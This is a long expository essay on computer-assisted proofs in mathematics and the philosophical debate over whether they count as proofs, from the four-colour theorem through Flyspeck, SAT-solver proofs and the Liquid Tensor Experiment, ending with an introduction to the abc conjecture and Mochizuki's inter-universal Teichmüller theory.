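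According to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, the list had 1,834 configurations, later cut to 1,482, and the computing took more than a thousand hours. Only a machine had checked this part of the proof. People checked by hand that the set was unavoidable, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea Blostein. This took over 400 pages, which almost nobody wanted to read.

Richard Lipton, a computer scientist who heard Haken lecture on the proof at Yale, recalls in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Haken could see at a glance whether a configuration was reducible. Haken had evidently learned something about maps that a reader would not learn from the printed proof or from running the programs.

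### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 Tymoczko published *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, which argued that accepting this proof changes what "proof" means. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be surveyable.
2. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility part of the Appel–Haken proof, and nobody could.
3. Mathematicians accept the theorem anyway, because they believe that the computers did what their programmers intended.
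4. That belief rests on experience of how machines behave, as a physicist's trust in an instrument does.
5. So either the theorem has no proof yet, or mathematics now accepts proofs that depend on a kind of experiment.

Tymoczko accepted the theorem and therefore the second option. Philosophers had usually held that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning its justification does not depend on experience. If Tymoczko is right, the four-colour theorem is an exception.

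Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a Martian mathematician called Simon, who wins respect with ordinary proofs and then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long to include, saying only that he has verified them. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they accept all the results on the grounds that "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form. Our reasons for trusting computers may be much better than the Martians' reasons for trusting Simon, but both are empirical.

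In a 1980 reply, Teller rejected Tymoczko's first premise. He argued that surveying is how we check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, computers give us a new way to check, much as better notation did, without changing the concept of proof. This seems right about the concept, but it doesn't address Tymoczko's fourth premise, since people who check a proof by machine are still relying on the machine.

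Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker challenged that premise in the same year. They agreed that the proof relies on empirical beliefs but denied that this was new. Anyone who uses a calculation in a proof has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out correctly, that the person or machine following them made no slips, and that the reported answer is the one the calculation produced. This applies equally to a person multiplying large numbers on paper. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that 1976 was a turning point, but it also makes a great deal of older mathematics empirical, which is a problem for anyone hoping to keep mathematics a priori.

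E. R. Swart, who had worked on reducibility, also saw the computer as an extension of pencil and paper. He argued that a long proof by hand can easily be less reliable than a program, especially if other people have repeated the calculation with their own programs. He proposed the word "agnogram" for a statement that people have verified as well as they can but still cannot trust as fully as a theorem. The term didn't catch on, but it would have suited the classification of finite simple groups in the 1980s.

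Burge's defence came in a 1998 paper on computer proof and other minds, which distinguished what makes knowledge possible from what justifies it. We need eyesight to read a proof, for example, but facts about our eyes are not among its premises. Burge held that we are entitled to accept an intelligible statement from a source that appears rational unless we have a reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement does not come from experience. The same can apply to a computer's output, so a person could know the four-colour theorem a priori by relying on a machine. The weak point is the condition about doubt, because programs often have bugs. Readers in 1976 had plenty of reason to worry about them, and once a reader has such a reason, only evidence about the particular program and machine will help.

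More recently, Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, argued that relying on machines does not make mathematics empirical, since nobody had accepted the extensive calculations supporting the then unproved Riemann hypothesis as a proof. The distinction is fair, because the four-colour computation covers every case and those calculations covered only a sample. But Tymoczko was asking whether the machine had really covered every case, and that question remains partly empirical. The replies do show that it is also partly empirical whether a tired person has checked a 400-page proof correctly.

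### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that neither logic nor machinery makes people believe a theorem. They were attacking program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. Its advocates wanted programming to be more like mathematics, but De Millo and colleagues thought those advocates had misunderstood mathematics.

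They described a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, then circulates a draft, then submits it to referees. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and all this activity builds confidence in it. They cited Kempe's proof as an example of how little a published proof guarantees. In another example, an American and a Japanese group of topologists made calculations that contradicted each other. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then obtained the American answer, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

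They argued that a formal verification can't go through any of this. It is long, shallow and unreadable, so nobody will discuss it or reuse it, and people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of output. They predicted that the verifier would never return "verified" for any real program.

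They were right that people would not read such proofs, and that turning what someone wants into a formal specification is an informal step that no machine can check. But they assumed that people must read a proof to have good grounds for trusting it. With a proof assistant, it is enough to trust the kernel. They also expected each verification to be useless for the next, but formal proofs now draw on large shared libraries. Researchers have since verified working systems, including a compiler and the core of an operating system.

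The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected to the paper at the time and sent a *Letter to the Editor*. In a note on that letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it left readers to choose between ignoring verification and accepting an unrealistic version of it that only naive enthusiasts believed in.

### A simpler proof, with more for the computer to do

The social process worked badly for the Appel–Haken proof. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas wrote in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994) that, as far as they knew, nobody by 1993 had made a complete independent check of even the part meant to be checked by hand. Unlike Tymoczko, who had worried about the computer, they thought its use might be a necessary evil and were more disturbed by the state of the hand-checked part.

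Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant writing programs and typing in descriptions of about 1,400 graphs. They thought it would be easier and more fun to make a new proof on the same general plan, which took them a year. Their proof, published in 1997, uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules.

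They multiplied the charges by ten to avoid fractions, so the total is 120 and a vertex of degree *d* starts with 10(6 − *d*). As before, some vertex must end up with a positive charge, and they had to show that one of the 633 configurations is always close to it. For high degrees they did this by hand. If no listed configuration is nearby, each neighbour gives the vertex at most 5, so it ends with at most 10(6 − *d*) + 5*d* = 60 − 5*d*, which is zero or less when *d* is 12 or more. Degrees 5 and 6 also have short proofs. Degrees 7 to 11 took about 13,000 lines, many of which need some thought to verify. They wrote these lines in a formal notation that a program could check. They estimated that a person could work through this part in a few months, but conceded that at such a length it was not "really" checkable by hand.

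On a workstation of the time, checking reducibility took about three hours and checking the 13,000 lines took about twenty minutes. The authors published their programs and data. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote separate programs in another language, ran them on two different processors and found no discrepancies. Another student independently checked the cases for degrees 7 to 11.

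The authors tried to limit the risk of human error. A more powerful reduction method would have let them use only 609 configurations, but it required a delicate safety check by hand, which they considered too dangerous. They also worried that the list in the computer file might differ from the drawings in the paper. One step relied on readers inspecting the drawings, so they had the program make the same check on the file.

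This largely solved the problem that had bothered them. *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023) credits streamlined approaches, especially this one, with winning full acceptance for the theorem, and calls it ironic that they used computers for more of the work. The irony is fairly mild, because anyone with the files could repeat the computer check, or write a new program and compare the answers, while a 400-page hand check is hard to repeat. Readers still had to trust the programs, at least until Georges Gonthier formalized the whole proof in 2005.

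The new proof did much less to help people understand the theorem. The authors say that they chose most of the discharging rules by trial and error and that the rules follow no particular pattern. Thomas wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was not yet fully understood. In their experiments, however, the authors were able to show that 14,051 of 15,165 plausible configurations were reducible. If reducible configurations are that common, it is less surprising that no map avoids them all, and a mistake about one of the 633 could probably have been repaired.

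*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a triangulation contains many separate places where a reduction is possible, and that the number of places grows in proportion to the triangulation's size. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one such place. Working on many at once makes it much faster to find a colouring. According to *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution* (Nield, 2026), a map with ten times as many regions now takes about ten times as long to colour, where the 1997 method took about a hundred times as long.

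This proof explains more about maps than any earlier one, but it also needs far more computation. The list has over 8,200 configurations, and the programs handle more than 2<sup>100</sup> possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They use a computer where a case analysis is easier to understand as code than written out by hand.

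## From exhausted referees to proof assistants, 1998–2022

Outsiders could check the 1997 four-colour proof by writing their own programs, but twelve referees could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Some other arrangements are equally dense, because each layer can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below.

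### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

One approach gives each ball the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's. The conjecture would follow at once if no region could be smaller than those in the pyramid, but a ball's neighbours can surround it so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so such a dense spot wastes room nearby, and a proof has to divide space in a way that accounts for this waste. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that much of the effort went into designing a good division.

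With the right division, it is enough to prove a statement about one ball and its neighbours. In the version Hales later used for the formal proof, every ball has radius 1. If a neighbour's centre is at distance *t* from the central ball's centre, where *t* is between 2 and 2.52, the neighbour scores (2.52 − *t*)/0.52. A ball that touches the central one scores 1, and a ball at distance 2.52 scores 0. The statement to prove is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the pyramid, each ball touches 12 others and the rest are too far away to count, so the total is exactly 12.

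The rest of the proof shows, with the help of three computer programs, that no cluster of balls scores more than 12.

1. Draw a graph with a vertex for each neighbour and edges between neighbours that are close together. Hales proved that the graph must satisfy a long list of conditions, and a program listed every graph that does. The original list had over 5,000.
2. For each graph, write down what the distances and angles in the cluster would have to satisfy. These conditions are hard to solve together, so a program replaces the complicated quantities with new variables. For example, suppose that *x* + *x*² ≤ 3 and *x* ≥ 2. If we write *y* for *x*², then *y* ≥ 4, so *x* + *y* is at least 6 and cannot be at most 3. A problem of this simplified kind is called a linear program, and computers solve them quickly. If the simplified conditions contradict one another, no such cluster exists. If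 they don't, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again.
3. The argument also relies on about a thousand inequalities in up to six variables. A third program proves them by interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. To show that *x* − arctan *x* is positive for *x* between 1 and 2, we can subtract the largest value of arctan *x*, about 1.107, from the smallest value of *x*. The result is negative, which proves nothing. But if we cut the range in half, we get 1 − 0.983 for the first half and 1.5 − 1.107 for the second. Both are positive, which completes the proof.

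### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof and assigned it to a dozen referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. Fejes Tóth's father, László, had proposed a strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. The manuscript had 250 pages, and the programs with their inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes, far too much to read. The referees checked for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the logic of the code. They held seminars that ran for full academic years.

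In July 2002, Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors, but they could not rule out a mistake in code they had not read. MacPherson told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The 99% was their own estimate of their confidence and was not calculated. An ordinary published proof may well deserve less confidence after one referee has read the difficult parts. These referees were unusual in reporting how far they had got.

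The writing, as well as the computing, made the proof hard to referee. Hales and Ferguson had written the manuscript's five papers as the computer finished each part of the work, and the notation changed from one to the next. MacPherson asked for a revision, but they did not want to spend another year on it. He later wondered whether the referees would have reached a verdict if they had started with a clearer text.

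The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. The editors of the *Annals* also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under it, referees would examine how authors had guarded against errors, but might not check the computer part line by line.

The referees had missed at least one mistake. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects an error in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. The referees had worried about the code, but the most serious error found later was in the written argument. Since it could be repaired, the referees were right to think the proof was essentially sound.

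### Flyspeck

Hales was unhappy about publishing the proof with a warning attached. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalize it, called Flyspeck after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He estimated that it would take 20 person-years, which turned out to be about right. About twenty people worked on it, mainly in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and finished in 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) is the official account and appeared in a journal in 2017. The proof scripts come to about half a million lines.

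| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The text, about 300 pages | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| The list of graphs | Isabelle | less than a day |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| The inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities took so long to check because HOL Light does not use the processor's built-in arithmetic. Each calculation is a small theorem that the kernel has to verify. An ordinary program could check the same inequalities in about ten hours.

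Somebody still has to read the statement, though not the half million lines of proof. It says that for any packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² of the centres lie within distance *r* of the origin. A container of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, so filling π/√18 of it takes π*r*³/√18 balls. The extra term allows for balls near the edge and matters less as the container grows. A mathematician can compare this with the Kepler conjecture in a few minutes. Mark Adams, who audited the project, advised auditors to go further and assume that the authors meant to deceive them.

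Flyspeck checked a revised proof, not the one from 1998. As Hales filled in the details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a new way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but required more computation. The list of graphs grew to 18,762. The same trade of shorter text for more computation had made the four-colour proof easier to check. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors, and they do not claim that the original proof was free of error.

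The proof has one weak point, a translation done by hand. Isabelle checked the list of graphs, and someone then translated the resulting theorem into HOL Light, where it serves as an assumption. A mistake in the translation could in principle undermine the whole proof, though translating involves no mathematical reasoning. To accept the rest, a sceptic needs to trust only HOL Light's kernel, which is a few hundred lines of code. The team also replayed the main part of the proof in another system, HOL Zero.

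None of this would satisfy someone who wants to know why the pyramid is best. When Hales started the project, Pierre Deligne, a leading geometer, objected that he believed a proof if he understood it. Hales, by contrast, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science to depend on. I think understanding and reliability are both reasonable to want, but Flyspeck provides only reliability.

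### Gonthier's two theorems

Georges Gonthier had to describe maps without pictures to write his 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq. A person can see from a drawing which regions share a border and whether any edges cross, but a proof assistant needs definitions it can calculate with.

Gonthier used hypermaps, which split each edge of a graph into two halves called darts. One rule takes each dart to the next one around its vertex, another takes it to the other half of its edge, and a third takes it around a face. Repeating a rule eventually leads back to the starting dart, so the vertices, edges and faces are the cycles of the three rules, and a computer can count them. If the graph is in one piece, it can be drawn without crossings, with the darts in the given order around each vertex, exactly when *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. Gonthier used this equation, originally a theorem about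 drawings, as the definition of a flat map. Hales adopted hypermaps for Flyspeck, and a colleague adapted Gonthier's proof-writing tools for HOL Light.

In 2012, after about six years, a team led by Gonthier finished a formal proof of Feit and Thompson's odd-order theorem, an early step in the classification of the finite simple groups. The difficulty lay in a long chain of abstract arguments rather than a large calculation. The team had an advantage over Hales, whose Flyspeck project had to start from a new proof that had never had a complete review. Hales points out that other projects have started from polished, second-generation proofs.

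### Two hundred terabytes

People had devised the main arguments in all these proofs, even where computers did most of the work. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek gave a proof whose main argument came from a SAT solver. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two sets so that neither contains a complete triple.

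The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first half of this theorem is easy to check, because a computer can go through a suitable division in a second. The second half requires ruling out every possible division, and the number of divisions, 2<sup>7825</sup>, has 2,356 digits.

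The encoding has a yes-or-no variable for each number, indicating which part it belongs to, and two conditions for each triple, which prevent its members from all being in the same part. A triple can be dropped if one of its numbers belongs to no other triple, because that number can be placed last, in whichever part avoids completing the triple. Repeating this reduces the number of variables from 6,494 to 3,745. The two parts are interchangeable, so the authors could fix the position of one number, and they chose 2,520 because it occurs in the most triples. They then split the remaining problem into a million cases, which took the solvers about two days on 800 processor cores.

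The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, which is too much to share, so the authors published a 68-gigabyte certificate. Anyone can use it to reconstruct the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and then check the proof in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check, on a newly generated version of the proof, using a formally verified checker. The check alone took 2,608 processor-days.

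The last number, 7,825, causes trouble because it completes a triple in whichever part it is placed. Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². Anyone with a calculator can check both equations in a minute, but the proof that those four numbers must be placed this way is spread across a million cases, and nobody has found a shorter one.

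The paper describes proofs from SAT solvers as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and leaves open whether this theorem has a proof that people could read. The chessboard puzzle is a reason not to assume that it has none, since that puzzle takes a solver an enormous search but can be proved in three sentences. But the Pythagorean triples problem may have no equivalent of the chessboard's colouring, which makes that short proof possible.

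### Scholze's doubts

Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof was right, whereas Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself. Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, had been working with Dustin Clausen on a replacement for topological spaces, the standard way to describe which points are close together. Topological spaces do not combine well with algebra. For example, the real numbers have a second copy in which every number is isolated from the rest. Matching each number in the second copy with the same number in the first is continuous and pairs all the numbers one to one. In ordinary algebra that would make the copies equivalent, but these two differ because the numbers are isolated in only one of them.

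Scholze and Clausen replaced topological spaces with condensed sets, which describe a space by how clouds of disconnected points map into it. The infinite decimals between 0 and 1 illustrate how such a cloud can produce a continuous line. They form a cloud because each new digit cuts the line into more separate pieces. To recover the line, we glue together every pair of decimals that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…. With condensed sets, the difference between the two copies of the real numbers becomes an object itself, which has only one point but is not trivial.

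For this to replace topology, it had to work for functional analysis, which studies spaces of functions and other infinite-dimensional spaces. That depended on a theorem about combining a space of measures on a cloud of points with a vector space that has a suitable notion of length to form a larger object. Roughly, the theorem is that the only way to combine them is to put them side by side, and that some higher-order versions of the question have no unexpected answers either.

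Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week in July 2019. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he finished it that Friday despite a hangover, because he did not think he could rebuild the argument after a weekend away. He wrote it down that November. A year later he still had doubts, and in December 2020 he published *Liquid tensor experiment*, a challenge to formalize the proof.

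In the post, Scholze was frank about the limits of peer review. He thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof, and as far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped before reaching it. Others would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He also worried that he could persuade people of a wrong proof. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he had later convinced some top mathematicians of a proof that contained a fatal mistake.

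Johan Commelin, who led the formalization in Lean, had the opposite worry. He feared he would spend two years on it and everyone would reply that they already knew the theorem because Scholze had proved it. Mathematicians had relied on the same kind of testimony for the quasithin case in the 1980s, but here Scholze himself was warning against it. Commelin asked Scholze to say publicly why the check mattered, which is partly why Scholze wrote the post.

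### How the team checked the proof

The team started with an outline, which they called a blueprint, and a chart showing which steps depended on which. Commelin posted individual lemmas on a discussion board, and volunteers picked the ones they knew how to do. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week on a result called Gordan's lemma. Scholze answered questions on the board throughout. About 15 people made substantial contributions, and most did not need to understand the whole argument, because Lean would reject any piece that did not fit.

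At the end of May 2021, they finished the part Scholze was most worried about. The Lean community's *Introducing Mathlib Changelog* announced the completion of the whole theorem on 14 July 2022.

Scholze reported in June 2021 that the written proof had been correct apart from small slips, though one had made him nervous for a day. He also said that he now understood why the proof worked. Gordan's lemma had required the team to formalize a fair amount of convex geometry, the study of shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. This led him to see that the proof turns a problem about real numbers, where convexity fails, into a convex problem about whole numbers. The team also simplified the proof, which had relied on an advanced construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution. When they wrote down which of its properties they needed, they found an easier object that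 had them.

Commelin (2022), in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, explains why a proof assistant might help with understanding. Scholze had found the proof hard because he was "unable to keep all the objects" in his memory at once, and he expected readers to have the same problem. Commelin had tried to follow it on paper and failed each time. With Lean, he could finish one lemma and forget its details, while the program kept track of the conditions and any changes to the definitions. The lemmas were no easier, but he had less to remember. Flyspeck had mainly replaced the referees, whereas this project also helped its participants learn the proof.

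The statement was harder to trust than the Kepler conjecture's because it depends on more than 1,000 definitions. A mistake in one of them could have led Lean to check a different theorem. The team therefore wrote five short files of examples, each showing that one of the main objects behaves as mathematicians expect. Commelin compares this to deciding that something is a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one. The examples are good evidence that the definitions are right, but they do not prove it.

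Scholze and Clausen had also done a lot of ordinary teaching. Scholze lectured on the theory in Bonn and put the notes online. They included a clean new proof of a known theorem, which encouraged people around the world to form reading groups. In Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up*, the set theorist Jeffrey Bergfalk recalls that Clausen wrote to him unexpectedly about a technical paper, and that he and Scholze asked the sort of questions a set theorist would want to work on. Even so, Commelin doubts that anyone in his reading group understood all the details. By 2026 other mathematicians were using condensed sets, but the ideas remained hard to learn, and Scholze was not sure how widely they would spread.

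## The abc conjecture and what Mochizuki's theory claims to do

The abc conjecture is much easier to understand than Scholze and Clausen's theorem, which Lean has checked, but mathematicians still disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved it. The conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and of their sum. Mochizuki posted his claimed proof in 2012 and calls the theory behind it inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT.

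### Radicals and quality

The radical of a whole number is the product of its distinct prime factors, each taken once. For example, 72 is 2³ × 3², so its radical, written rad(72), is 2 × 3 = 6. Now take positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with no common factor and with *a* + *b* = *c*. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, however small, only finitely many of these triples satisfy

*c* > rad(*abc*)<sup>1+ε</sup>.

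In most triples *c* is far smaller than the radical. For 4 + 127 = 131, the radical is 2 × 127 × 131 = 33,274. Exceptions occur when high powers of small primes happen to add up, as in 1 + 8 = 9, where *abc* is 72 and the radical is only 6.

Number theorists measure how exceptional a triple is by its quality, log *c* / log rad(*abc*), which is the power to which we must raise the radical to get *c*. The quality of 1 + 8 = 9 is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. The highest known quality belongs to a triple that Eric Reyssat found:

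2 + 3<sup>10</sup> × 109 = 23<sup>5</sup>, or 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343.

The only primes involved are 2, 3, 23 and 109, so the radical is 15,042 and the quality is about 1.63.

In these terms, the conjecture is that for any limit greater than 1, such as 1.1 or 1.01, only finitely many triples have a quality above that limit. The limit cannot be 1 itself, because infinitely many triples have a quality above 1. For example, 9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 is always a multiple of 8, so its radical is at most a quarter of its size. The triple 1 + (9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) = 9<sup>*n*</sup> therefore has a radical of less than three quarters of *c* for every *n*. For *n* = 3, this gives 1 + 728 = 729, with a radical of 546 and a quality of 1.05.

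High qualities are rare. Among triples with *c* below 10<sup>18</sup>, more than 14 million have a quality above 1, but only 160 have a quality above 1.4. No list of examples can settle the conjecture, and the proven bounds still allow *c* to grow exponentially with the radical.

The abc conjecture is difficult because it is about addition, while primes are defined by multiplication. *Fukugen* (Fesenko, 2016), an exposition by one of IUT's main supporters, quotes Michel Waldschmidt's description of abc as "a kind of balance or tension between addition and multiplication". Mochizuki's approach is to separate the two operations and measure how much one of them can change while the other stays fixed.

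### What would follow from abc

Suppose that *x<sup>p</sup>* + *y<sup>q</sup>* = *z<sup>r</sup>*, where the three powers have no common factor and 1/*p* + 1/*q* + 1/*r* is less than 1. The radical is at most *xyz*. If we write *c* for *z<sup>r</sup>*, then *x* is less than *c*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, *y* is less than *c*<sup>1/*q*</sup> and *z* is *c*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so the radical is less than *c* to the power 1/*p* + 1/*q* + 1/*r*. This exponent is at most 41/42, which it reaches when *p*, *q* and *r* are 2, 3 and 7 in some order. Every solution therefore has a quality above 42/41, so abc would imply the Fermat–Catalan conjecture that there are only finitely many solutions, even when the exponents vary. Only ten solutions are known, including 1 + 8 = 9, which can be written as 1<sup>7</sup> + 2<sup>3</sup> = 3<sup>2</sup>.

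By the same calculation, any solution to Fermat's equation, *x<sup>n</sup>* + *y<sup>n</sup>* = *z<sup>n</sup>*, would give a triple with a quality above *n*/3. If no triple had a quality of 2 or more, Fermat's Last Theorem would follow for every exponent from 6 upwards, and the smaller exponents have had proofs since the nineteenth century. The abc conjecture implies only that there is some highest quality, not that it is below 2, so it shows only that the equation has no solutions once *n* is large enough.

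### Szpiro's conjecture

IUT is aimed at proving a conjecture about elliptic curves that Lucien Szpiro proposed a few years before abc. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation *y*² = *f*(*x*), where *f* is a cubic with three different roots. The curve's discriminant measures how far apart the roots are. A prime is bad for the curve if two of the roots leave the same remainder when divided by it. The conductor is roughly the product of the bad primes.

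Every abc triple gives a curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*)(*x* + *b*). The cubic on the right has roots 0, *a* and −*b*, whose differences are *a*, *b* and *c*, so the curve's discriminant is 16(*abc*)². For 1 + 8 = 9, the discriminant is 16 × 72² = 82,944, and the bad primes are 2 and 3. The discriminant depends on the full size of *abc*, while the conductor is close to the radical.

Szpiro's conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, the discriminant (in its smallest form) is at most a constant times the conductor to the power 6 + ε. For the curve of a triple, this means roughly that (*abc*)² is at most rad(*abc*)<sup>6</sup>, so *abc* is at most rad(*abc*)³. If *a*, *b* and *c* are of similar size, then *c* is at most about rad(*abc*), as the abc conjecture requires. If *a* is tiny, the bound on *c* is weaker. A slightly stronger form of Szpiro's conjecture avoids this weakening and is equivalent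 to the abc conjecture.

### Recovering numbers from their symmetries

Before 2012 Mochizuki was a leading figure in anabelian geometry, which tries to recover number systems and curves from groups of symmetries. A number field is the system we get by adding a few solutions of polynomial equations, such as √2, to the fractions. Its absolute Galois group consists of all the ways to rearrange the solutions of polynomial equations over that field without disturbing addition or multiplication. By a theorem of Neukirch, Ikeda and Uchida, two number fields with the same absolute Galois group are the same, so the group, which has only one operation, determines both addition and multiplication in the field.

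Project LANA (2026), a group led by Fumiharu Kato that is studying IUT with the aim of formalizing it, gives an elementary example of such a recovery. The rearrangements of *n* objects form a group. Suppose we have only its multiplication table, which shows the result of combining each pair of rearrangements but does not mention the objects. If *n* is at least 3 and not 6, we can reconstruct the objects and work out how each element moves them. When *n* is 6, the table has an extra symmetry that exchanges the rearrangements that swap one pair of objects with those that swap three pairs at once, so we cannot tell from the table which is which.

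Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether a similar recovery is possible for hyperbolic curves, which include elliptic curves with a point removed. In this case the group is the fundamental group, which describes the symmetries of the curve's coverings. According to Fesenko, Mochizuki proved Grothendieck's conjecture in 1995, and in 2008 showed how to rebuild a number field step by step from the fundamental group of a suitable curve. IUT depends on explicit procedures of this kind. It deliberately breaks number systems apart and uses the groups, which survive, to rebuild them.

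### The four papers

Mochizuki posted the four IUT papers on his website in August 2012. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012) described them as about 500 pages long and resting on thousands of pages of Mochizuki's earlier work, much of which had not been peer reviewed. The published versions total just over 700 pages. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) lists 17 background papers, nearly all by Mochizuki alone, totalling almost 1,300 pages.

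The vocabulary was also new. The opening paragraph of the fourth paper, which O'Neil reproduces, mentions Hodge theaters, the log-theta-lattice and "splitting monoids of LGP-monoids". *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III* (Mochizuki, 2012) describes Hodge theaters as "miniature models of conventional scheme theory". Scheme theory is the standard modern language for the geometry of equations. "Inter-universal" refers to working between two such settings, or universes, whose additions and multiplications cannot both be matched.

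### Gluing two rings by a power map

In his 2026 report, Mochizuki explains the plan with a much simpler model. A ring is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the whole numbers with their negatives. The model raises every nonzero element of a ring to the power *N*, where *N* is a whole number of 2 or more. This preserves multiplication but not addition. With *N* = 2, the equation 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is true, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is false.

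Two copies of the ring can be glued by treating *x<sup>N</sup>* in the first copy and *x* in the second as the same object. This gluing preserves products but not sums. A statement about the glued objects makes sense in both copies if it uses only multiplication, or an abstract group of symmetries that acts on both.

Project LANA gives another example of what two rings can share. We can match the prime numbers with the irreducible polynomials whose coefficients are remainders on division by 3, since both rings have unique factorization and there are infinitely many of each. Highest common factors then agree, because they depend only on the factorizations. But the matching does not preserve addition, since 1 + 1 is prime in the whole numbers but equals −1 in the polynomials, which is not irreducible.

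Mochizuki wants a single procedure that starts from what the copies share and reconstructs enough of both rings, up to a controlled error. He acknowledges that this looks hopeless in general, but gives an elementary case where it works. If *N* is a prime and we ignore multiples of *N*, the *N*th-power map preserves addition. With *N* = 3, for example, (2 + 3)³ = 125 and 2³ + 3³ = 35 differ by 90, a multiple of 3.

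Such a procedure would be valuable because of its effect on heights. In the model, the height of *x* is *h* = log |*x*|, so the height of *x<sup>N</sup>* is *Nh*. If one description fits both copies, it assigns nearly the same height to *x<sup>N</sup>* and *x*, and then

*Nh* ≤ *h* + *C*, which gives *h* ≤ *C*/(*N* − 1),

where *C* is the largest possible error. Suppose that *N* is 11 and *C* is 50. Then *h* is at most 5. A height of 20 is impossible, because 11 × 20 = 220 and the description allows at most 70. The bound is only useful if *C* does not itself grow in proportion to (*N* − 1)*h*.

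This cannot work for every whole number, since whole numbers have no upper limit. IUT applies the idea to the discriminants of elliptic curves, for which Szpiro's conjecture predicts a bound.

### Where the power map comes from

For some elliptic curves, mathematicians already have a proof of this type. The proof uses *p*-adic numbers, a system in which a number counts as small if a high power of the prime *p* divides it. IUT considers curves whose bad primes are all of a convenient kind. At a bad prime *p*, the curve then looks like the nonzero *p*-adic numbers under multiplication, except that multiplying by a certain number *q* makes no difference. The power of *p* that divides *q* is the same as the power that divides the discriminant. The height *h* of the *q*'s from all the bad primes together is the logarithm of the discriminant.

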